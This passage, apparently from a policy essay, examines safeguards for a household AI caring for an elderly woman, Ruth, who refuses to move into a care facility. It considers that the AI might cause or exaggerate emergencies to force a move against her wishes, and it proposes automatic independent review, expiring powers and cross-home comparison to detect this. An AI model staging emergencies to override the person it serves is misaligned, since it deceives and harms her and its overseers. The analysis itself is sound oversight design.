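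Even 0.04 points is a gain if a false alarm takes no effort. The score should therefore exclude time Ruth spends away from home because of an emergency.

A short expiry works only if reviewers are quick. If a review took 16 days, as second opinions do for many detained patients, a three-day power would end long before anyone had examined it. Officials would then be tempted to extend the power to cover the delay. The designer should instead pay for reviewers who can respond within three days, and let the power lapse if they do not.

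The review should start automatically, because Ruth may be too ill to ask for one. Autoland already notifies Garmin by satellite when it activates, but a manufacturer is not an independent reviewer. Ruth's reviewer should receive the sensor recordings directly, along with the ambulance crew's notes and the pharmacist's records, and should try to establish whether the emergency was real and what caused it. An outside body could also compare homes, and should investigate if household AIs report more emergencies for people who refused to move than for equally frail people who were never asked to.

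The rule for cars suggests a further limit. After a second emergency within, say, a month, the AI could be limited to calling for help until the reviewer has finished. It must keep the duty to call for help, because an AI that risked losing that too might stay silent during a real emergency.

Finally, an emergency decision must not settle the original dispute. A temporary stay can easily become permanent. H.L.'s four and a half months in Bournewood Hospital began with one bad day at a day centre. Even if the AI gains nothing from the stay itself, it benefits from causing the emergency if the stay raises the chance of a permanent move by more than about 29 percentage points.

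To keep the stay from leading to a move, nobody should sell or rent out her house, end her home care or treat the stay as a successful trial of the facility. A finding of incapacity made during the emergency should apply only to emergency decisions. Any decision about the move should wait until doctors have tried to restore her capacity and a separate assessor has seen her.

If Ruth fell because she can no longer manage the stairs, that should still be addressed after the emergency. Her daughter or a doctor can raise the fall in the ordinary procedure, along with the reviewer's conclusion about its cause, and Ruth can then say whether she would accept a stairlift or a bed downstairs.
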